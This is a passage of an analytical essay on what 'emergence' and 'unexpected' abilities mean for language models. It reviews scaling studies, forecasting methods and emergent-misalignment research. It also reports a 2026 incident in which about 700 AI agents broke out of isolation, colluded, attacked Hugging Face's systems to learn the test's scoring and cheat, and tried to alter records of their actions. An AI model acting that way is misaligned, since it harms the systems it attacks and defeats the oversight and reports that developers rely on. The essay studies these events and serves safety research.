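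Other findings are also mixed. Gu and colleagues, whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, the model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. This threshold also appeared in the loss. Sun and Wang, by contrast, analysed 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 models on another six, and found no sharp transition on any of them. But pooling so many models could hide jumps. If model families acquire an ability at different sizes, the average will rise smoothly even if every family jumps.

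*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measurements, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time, and takes this as evidence that the network has reorganised itself. The shared timing makes it less likely that the abrupt change is an artefact of a single measure, but word length and vocabulary are only indirect evidence of how the network works internally.

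*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all of the reported jumps. Sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures, in the losses on single examples and in a network's internal representations during one training run. Researchers do not yet know which changes in behaviour reflect changes in mechanism. As McKenzie notes, physicists have an advantage here because a new state of matter usually comes with an *order parameter*, a quantity such as magnetisation that marks the change. Language model researchers have not agreed on an equivalent.

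### Knowledge in and knowledge out

Krakauer and colleagues, who want evidence from inside the network rather than scores, don't think that emergence requires a discontinuity at all.

They begin by saying that widely accepted part-whole conditions are necessary for emergence but not sufficient. Their minimum signature of emergence is a condition on descriptions. It requires a coarse-graining together with a compressed description that remains predictive. In fluid dynamics, for example, a few bulk quantities such as pressure *screen off* the molecules, meaning that someone who knows the bulk quantities doesn't need to know about the molecules to predict what the fluid will do. This is close to closure. Parts appear in the examples but not in the signature.

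They add that the word "emergence" typically applies when a system meets at least some of five conditions:

- *Scaling*: adding more components of a generic kind produces a new organisation, which permits a simpler description.
- *Criticality*: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation permits a new description.
- *Compression*: the system uses compressed representations internally to work better or more cheaply.
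- *Novel bases*: the system develops an internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- *Generalisation*: capabilities that come from one task help with different ones.

Only scaling refers explicitly to adding components. Criticality requires both a rapid change and a new organisation that permits a new description, so a jump in scores is not enough to establish it.

Krakauer and colleagues then distinguish two settings in which emergence occurs. In *knowledge-out* emergence, many simple components following simple rules produce something complex. Quartz, for instance, generates a voltage when squeezed because of how its atoms are bonded. In *knowledge-in* emergence, the system takes in structured information from a complex environment, as brains and economies do. Language models belong in this second category because training adjusts each parameter individually using an enormous amount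 of human writing.

They draw the distinction because impressive behaviour in a knowledge-in system may simply reflect what was put into it. Any computer program, for example, has a high-level description that ignores the electrons, yet we rarely call programs emergent, because somebody designed them to do what they do. A program may also fail completely until the programmer adds one last loop. Its performance then jumps, but no one would call the result emergent, which is a good argument against relying on jumps in performance to identify emergence.

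It's less clear that a system's origin should affect whether it counts as emergent. Suppose two networks had the same weights, one through training and the other by chance. Any compressed description that worked for one would work for the other, so by the minimum signature either both are emergent or neither is. The distinction works better as a warning about evidence. Krakauer and colleagues mostly use it this way, since they accept flocks as a knowledge-in case because evolution shaped the birds. For such systems, they want evidence of both the global property and the local mechanism that produces it.

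Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence for emergence in language models provocative but incomplete. They apply this judgment to all three common kinds of claim, which concern sharp improvements, abilities that nobody trained for, and internal "world models". The best-known world model is in OthelloGPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it. This finding didn't involve scaling, so the definition based on model size doesn't apply. Krakauer and colleagues note that another study suggested the representation was more like a large collection of rules of thumb than a compact model. They also consider the evidence that the network uses the representation to predict moves weak.

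They also distinguish an emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which is the internal use of coarse-grained concepts to solve a broad range of problems. Pocket calculators have impressive capabilities but aren't intelligent in this sense. In their view, language models have shown emergent capabilities at best.

Berti and colleagues adopt this approach. They ask whether a simple mechanism inside the network tracks the ability, whether interfering with the mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether knowing the mechanism's state makes the individual weights unnecessary for predicting the behaviour. They say most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue are still untested in this way.

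The approach fits poorly with the strict description-based definition, which requires something that can't be recovered from the detailed description. To show that OthelloGPT represents the board, researchers need a procedure for reading the board off the activity of its neurons, and that procedure is a translation. Finding a representation is therefore evidence for emergence as Krakauer and colleagues understand it, but it can count against emergence on the strict definition, unless some law or explanation about the board still can't be recovered from the weights. Humphreys drew a similar conclusion about image-recognition networks.

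### Whether everything a network learns is emergent

Havlík takes a much broader view. He concludes that the abilities of trained networks "must be emergent", whatever the shape of the graph, because a whole network can do things that no single neuron can, such as recognise a cat or hold a conversation. On this view, scale, training loss and sudden improvement are only side effects or partial causes.

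This has the advantage of not depending on which other models exist or how anyone scores them. It also offers an answer to Lu and colleagues, who denied that the abilities were really emergent because models tested without worked examples in the prompt did little better than chance on all but two of 22 tasks. Havlík replies that taking in inputs is part of what a network does, so the ability to use examples belongs to the network as much as any other ability.

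A definition this broad doesn't distinguish one learned ability from another. If an ability is emergent whenever the whole has it and the parts don't, then putting a full stop at the end of a sentence is as emergent as proving a theorem. A pocket calculator's ability to add would also qualify, since none of its transistors can add. Even under this definition, though, not everything a network does would be emergent. If a network only has to report whether a number is greater than five, a single neuron could do the whole job, because neurons compare a total with a threshold.

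Havlík also includes Bedau's requirement that simulation be the only possible derivation, which for a network means training it. Havlík cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about a ten-billionth can affect a network as much as restarting with completely different random numbers.

This shows that the exact resulting network is hard to predict, but not that its abilities are equally hard to predict. Zhao and colleagues found that 80 seeds gave much the same general training loss. The difficulty of predicting the network also doesn't rule out an undiscovered shortcut. So Havlík's argument makes it plausible that many abilities of large networks are weakly emergent, but not that all of them must be.

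In another common usage, an ability is emergent if nobody trained the model for it. This definition is hard to apply because language models train on text about almost everything. For example, a model's training text contains plenty of sums even if nobody set out to teach it addition. Krakauer and colleagues argue more generally that such claims become weaker the more information about the world language contains. Havlík also mentions a usage that Rogers and Luccioni found in the literature, in which a property is emergent if the model learned it from its training data. Together, these two usages would cover nearly everything a model can do.

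The definitions give quite different verdicts on the same evidence:

| Definition | A jump in a benchmark score | A smooth rise in loss-based measures | A new internal representation | An ability nobody trained for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts-based | Emergent if interacting components produce the ability and none has it alone | Same test as for a jump | Emergent if several interacting neurons produce it, but not if one neuron is enough | Same test as for a jump |
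| Description-based, strict version | Undecided, because a score is only one description | Not emergent if the task score follows from the loss | Emergent only if some term, law or explanation can't be recovered from the weights | Undecided, because training history is not a relation between descriptions |
| Wei and colleagues | Emergent if the smaller models' trend did not predict it | Not emergent by that measure, though the task score may still jump | No verdict, because the definition covers only performance | Emergent only if smaller models lack it and their trend did not predict it |
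| Du and colleagues | Emergent if the ability appears only below a certain training loss | Not emergent if it improves from the start | No verdict | Emergent only if models with a higher training loss lack it |
| Krakauer and colleagues | Undecided without evidence from inside the network | Undecided, because emergence needs no jump | Emergent if it is compressed and predictive, and the network succeeds by using it | Undecided without evidence from inside the network |
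| Havlík | Emergent, but not because of the jump | Emergent, despite the smoothness | Emergent if it belongs to the network as a whole | Emergent, as are the abilities people did train for |

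## When a capability counts as unexpected

Most of the definitions in that table don't mention anyone's expectations, so under them, whether an ability is emergent doesn't depend on whether it surprised anyone. Krakauer and colleagues object that researchers studying language models often treat unexpectedness as emergence, and they ask what "cannot be predicted" is supposed to mean.

All four combinations occur. On a parts-based definition, examples are:

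| | Expected | Unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Water freezes at 0°C | The fractional steps in Hall resistance, when physicists first saw them |
| Not emergent | Two one-kilogram bags of flour weigh two kilograms together | A bug in the marking program makes a model's score jump |

Water freezes because its molecules hold one another in place, though no single molecule is solid. People knew when to expect ice long before they knew about molecules, so a prediction doesn't require a theory of the parts. The alternation in the logistic map, which is emergent by Standish's definition, also begins at a setting that anyone can calculate in advance.

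A bug in the marking program could cause a jump in scores. Suppose the right answer is 1024 and the program rejects "1,024". A smaller model writes the comma and scores zero, while a larger one leaves it out and scores 90 percent. Both models could do the sum, but the jump would surprise anyone who saw only the scores.

### Three meanings of "unexpected"

A result can be unexpected in at least three senses:

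- *A particular forecaster did not expect it.* This is a fact about a person or group at a certain date. The surprise test from artificial life relies on this sense, which is why simulated flocks could stop passing it without changing.
- *A stated method of extrapolation gave a different answer.* Wei and colleagues' definition relies on this sense, since it refers to the trend in smaller models' scores. Anyone can check such a claim by applying the method to the same data.
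- *No method short of running the system would have given the right answer.* Bedau's weak emergence is of this kind.

The second sense depends heavily on the method. Three ways of extending the smaller GPT-3 models' addition scores, 1 percent at 6 billion parameters and 8 percent at 13 billion, to 175 billion give very different forecasts:

| What the forecaster extends | Forecast |
|---|---|
| The score, in a straight line against the logarithm of model size | 32% |
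| −ln(score), as a power of model size | 72% |
| ln(score / (1 − score)), in a straight line against the logarithm of model size | 99% |

The largest model scored 80 percent, far above the first method's prediction and below the last method's. The middle method, which follows from Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, came closest. But two points are very little evidence, and it's easy to pick a curve that fits once you know the answer.

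In an explainer on emergent abilities, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly points out that Schaeffer and colleagues found the smoother measures in their mirage paper only after other researchers had reported the jumps, so their results don't show that anyone could have predicted the jumps. The House Science Committee nonetheless wrote that the paper had "debunked" emergent abilities. CSET adds that all-or-nothing scores often matter more in practice, because a model that can almost do a task may be no more useful than one that can't do it at all.

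The third sense is the strongest and, as with Bedau's definition, the hardest to establish. It also needs a definition of "running". For a language model, running the system presumably means training it to completion, but researchers have also tried forecasting from a smaller model or from the start of the same training run, neither of which is a complete run of the system.

### How well researchers can predict abilities

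Developers can predict a model's average loss on text fairly reliably from smaller models, but its performance on particular tasks is harder to predict. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues proposed *observational scaling laws*, which infer a few underlying variables from existing models' test scores and use them in place of size to predict performance. The same year, Snell and colleagues tried *fine-tuning*, or further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Fine-tuning on a task can bring out an ability in models otherwise too small to show it, which can help developers estimate how large a model must be to have that ability without fine-tuning.

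Later work showed how often simple forecasts fail. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Scores did so on 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the others, they got worse, went up and down, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to read. Only the jumps resemble emergent abilities in Wei and colleagues' sense, so the remaining 61 percent is not a count of emergent abilities and includes many tasks that were unpredictable in other ways.

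The trends also changed with the experimental setup. On a test of common-sense questions, scores went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other details. In another comparison, changing the text used to measure the loss changed which of two training collections seemed to produce better models. Lourie and colleagues took their data from only two projects, and they acknowledge that better techniques may overcome these difficulties.

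Some newer forecasts are quite accurate. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes forecasts for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as any used to make the forecast, with an average error of less than 3 percentage points. The researchers reasonably fitted their curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were noisy. But this means the method can't predict when an ability will first appear, since it has no data to fit if every small model scores near chance.

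Better measures also make performance easier to predict. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used the first 80,000 steps of training to predict accuracy on ten tests after 1.4 million steps. Measures based on expert solutions to each task gave a typical error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the loss and 5.5 for the amount of computation. The loss and the amount of computation are the same for every task, which may be why they do worse. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of such methods, choosing measures carefully removes only some of the irregularity.

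Another approach is to look inside the network for signs that an ability is about to appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied small language models and even simpler networks that acquire certain abilities abruptly. Howe forecast when each training run would acquire the ability by watching for internal structures that researchers already knew tend to form first. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its warning typically came only 50 steps before the ability appeared. Howe also checked for false alarms using 33 networks deliberately prevented from acquiring the ability, either by removing data or by changing the design.

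If these results hold up, and if several components produce the ability together, they are a good AI example of a predicted emergent change. The results come from one author and apply only to small models and to abilities with known precursors. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) may explain why such precursors exist. It reports that changing a handful of *attention heads*, the components that let a model draw on earlier words, can bring out an ability before it would appear naturally.

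Even a perfect forecast based on a model's size or training would miss some changes in capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites models that became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. The models' weights hadn't changed, so the surprise came from a new way of using them. The report concludes that researchers can't yet tell whether new methods will make such leaps more predictable, and that they disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are.

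### A forecast of 14 percent

Forecasts by people show more clearly who expected what. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score on the hard problems of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

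The institute takes this as evidence that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But the problems change each quarter, and the institute warns that scores on later sets may be lower. According to a reader's comment under the article, the set had only 15 problems. If so, 33 percent means five correct answers and 14 percent means about two, a difference of about three problems. A model with a 14 percent chance of solving each problem independently would solve five or more about one time in twenty. The forecast was for the best score by any model, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

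The reader also said that the best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but that between them they had solved three different ones. By that count, GPT-5.2 solved two problems that no earlier model had. Whether this looks like a leap depends partly on whether GPT-5.2 is compared with the best single model or with all of them together.

A quarter of the *superforecasters* on the panel, people with unusually good forecasting records, expected at least 60 percent by 2030. A result can therefore surprise the median expert but not someone else in the same survey. The score also provides no evidence about emergence, because nobody compared two descriptions of the model or tested how its components produced the answers.

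Forecasters can also improve with practice. CSET mentions competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Researchers' 2021 forecasts for 2022 were far too low, but the 2022 forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate.

### Narrow training, broad misconduct

*Emergent misalignment* was a different kind of surprise. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the original experiment, which Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

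This isn't emergence in Wei and colleagues' sense, because the model didn't get bigger. A definition based on interacting parts does apply, since no single neuron produces the praise for dictators, but it applies equally to the model's good behaviour before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed only the strength of the connections between neurons, so to explain the new behaviour, we need to know which of those changes mattered.

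*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) explains the surprise in terms that sound description-based. We would describe the training task as writing insecure code and the result as something like being evil, which are different concepts. But the first phrase describes the training examples and the second describes how the model behaves afterwards, so the mismatch explains why people were surprised without showing that anything is emergent on a description-based definition.

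A better pair of descriptions is the network's activity and the character it seems to adopt. Wang and colleagues broke the activity of OpenAI's GPT-4o into about two million patterns and looked for those that grew stronger after fine-tuning. One, which they called the "toxic persona", normally responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misconduct, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misconduct. They suggest that the model learned many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad code or advice strengthens the characters likely to produce it, along with their other bad habits.

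Increased activity in the persona was also an early sign of misconduct. It appeared when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad and the score on the researchers' misconduct test was still zero. The test did not show misconduct until 25 percent of the health advice examples or 75 percent of the code examples were bad. So researchers who tracked internal measurements might have expected a change that was unexpected from test answers alone.

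Nadaf's experiments suggest that the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the original 14-billion-parameter model the same responses to read under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in the model's activity lay mostly along a few directions, which were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the identified directions to the original model raised the rate to as high as 45.4 percent.

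This resembles Wimsatt's test of removing a part, although the "part" is a direction spread over many neurons, much as a normal mode is spread over two masses. It also weakens the idea that fine-tuning created something new, since the model already had the structure. But the evidence comes from a single model, and removing the directions also prevented it from learning the narrow task. Nadaf also did not find Betley and colleagues' contrast between insecure and educational code in the model's answers. If anything, misaligned answers were slightly more common after training on the educational version.

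Finding such a character in the network's activity can support a claim of emergence on Krakauer and colleagues' account but count against it on the strict description-based definition. The same is true of the board inside OthelloGPT.

### New measurements for misconduct

The description-based view is perhaps more useful here for the tests it suggests. If a new kind of behaviour needs new terms, a single rate of misconduct may hide what has changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) replaced the single rate with separate measurements of eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, flattery and hostility to humans. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen sets of examples and tested them on 3,202 questions. Some models with nearly the same overall rate differed greatly across the eight behaviours.

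Domingues and colleagues also specified what would not count as emergent misalignment. A model trained to give bad medical advice doesn't qualify merely by giving more of it, so they left out questions on the subject of the training. They measured general competence to avoid mistaking confusion for malice, and they trained comparison models on the same questions with good answers. These checks protect against a misleading label, but they don't show that the eight behaviours form a good macro-description, which would also require the behaviours to predict what a model will do next.

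Some reported surprises fail such checks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment in which a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately. The effect was largely due to differences in the length of the training responses. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, the models could again be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Much of the surprising result was therefore closer to the comma bug than to emergence.

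Misalignment is also partly predictable before training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected over 5,000 forecasting questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on particular data would clearly increase a particular kind of misconduct. Leading AI models did little better than chance when asked directly. The best ranked a case where misconduct increased above one where it didn't about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

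The researchers then combined four pieces of information in a simple formula: how strongly the data pushed towards the misconduct in question, how strongly it pushed towards any misconduct, how common that kind of misconduct was after other training, and how prone the model already was to it. This method ranked the cases correctly 80 percent of the time. Its average squared error was 0.134. Since misconduct increased in about 22 percent of the test cases, always forecasting 22 percent would give an error of

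0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.172

so the formula removes about a fifth of the error. That is useful but far from reliable. The method also predicts answers to multiple-choice questions, which Chen and colleagues regard as only a proxy for behaviour in open conversation. Still, the same outcome can be unexpected by an AI model that reads the data and expected by a formula that uses its own reading of the same data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise report that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict its alignment scores afterwards.

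### Seven hundred agents

In July 2026, AI *agents*, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' computer security skills and had meant to keep them isolated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

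A parts-based definition is easy to apply here because the components are separate agents and their interactions are on record. According to Wijk and colleagues, the group reached milestones that single agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. Some agents distributed work to others, and some ran experiments that gave the group information but were likely to ruin their own chances in the test.

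However, a group can succeed where an individual would fail without any interaction. If one agent working alone had a 1 percent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 700 isolated agents would solve it is

1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%

and nobody would need to call the result emergent. The evidence that agents built on one another's findings makes this explanation less likely, but the clearest test would be a controlled comparison. Researchers could give the same tasks to the same number of agents with and without a way to communicate, in a secure setting, and compare the best results. They could also vary the number of agents, to see whether cooperation begins at some threshold. Testing one agent at a time would reveal none of this.

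A description-based definition explains less about the incident. The investigators sorted the messages by purpose and counted them hour by hour, which is a macro-description of the group. They used it to work out what had happened but didn't test whether it could predict what the group would do next. A forecast based on message counts might warn a developer sooner than reading thousands of transcripts. But such a test is needed because of the number of agents and the contact between them.

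Whether the attack was unexpected depends on whose expectations we consider. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had got wrong before joining the investigation: the scale, the amount of communication, the agents' aims, their willingness to make sacrifices for one another, and their attempts to alter records of their own actions. She had assumed, for example, that a few agents had broken out separately. Her list is unusually good evidence of what one well-informed person expected. But she was partly correcting mistaken beliefs about something that had already happened, so her surprise doesn't show that no method could have predicted it. One reader replied that the incident hadn't surprised them and wondered why.

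METR, the AI evaluation organisation where Cotra works, later proposed questions for such investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists several, including whether the misbehaviour appeared suddenly or unexpectedly and whether different copies of a model had colluded. It's sensible to ask these separately, because agents could collude exactly as forecasters had warned, and a single agent could do something nobody had foreseen.

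A developer who thought of emergence only in terms of interacting agents might test large groups thoroughly but overlook what fine-tuning had done to each agent. Looking only for new descriptions of a single model, another developer might measure eight kinds of misconduct without ever letting two models communicate. These tests answer different questions, so developers can run both without first settling the definition.

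### Questions for a claim of unexpected emergence

Someone who hears that an AI system has an "unexpected emergent ability" can ask five questions.

- **Which two descriptions?** They should describe the same system at the same time, not a small model and a large one, or a model and its training examples.
- **Which components?** In a single network they might be neurons, attention heads or directions of activity, and in a group they might be whole agents. The claim should also specify how they interact and what happens when someone removes one or cuts the connection between them.
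- **Whose expectation?** The answer should be a named forecaster or a stated method, together with a date. A forecast written down beforehand is much better evidence than a memory of being surprised.
- **Which metric?** It helps to know whether partial credit would make the change look gradual, how many questions the test contained, and whether an error in the marking could produce the same result.
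- **What result would refute it?** If the claim is that interaction produces an ability, it fails if isolated components do equally well. If the claim is that one description can't be translated into another, a working translation refutes it. If the claim is that only a complete run could have revealed the ability, a method that reliably predicts it from less is enough.
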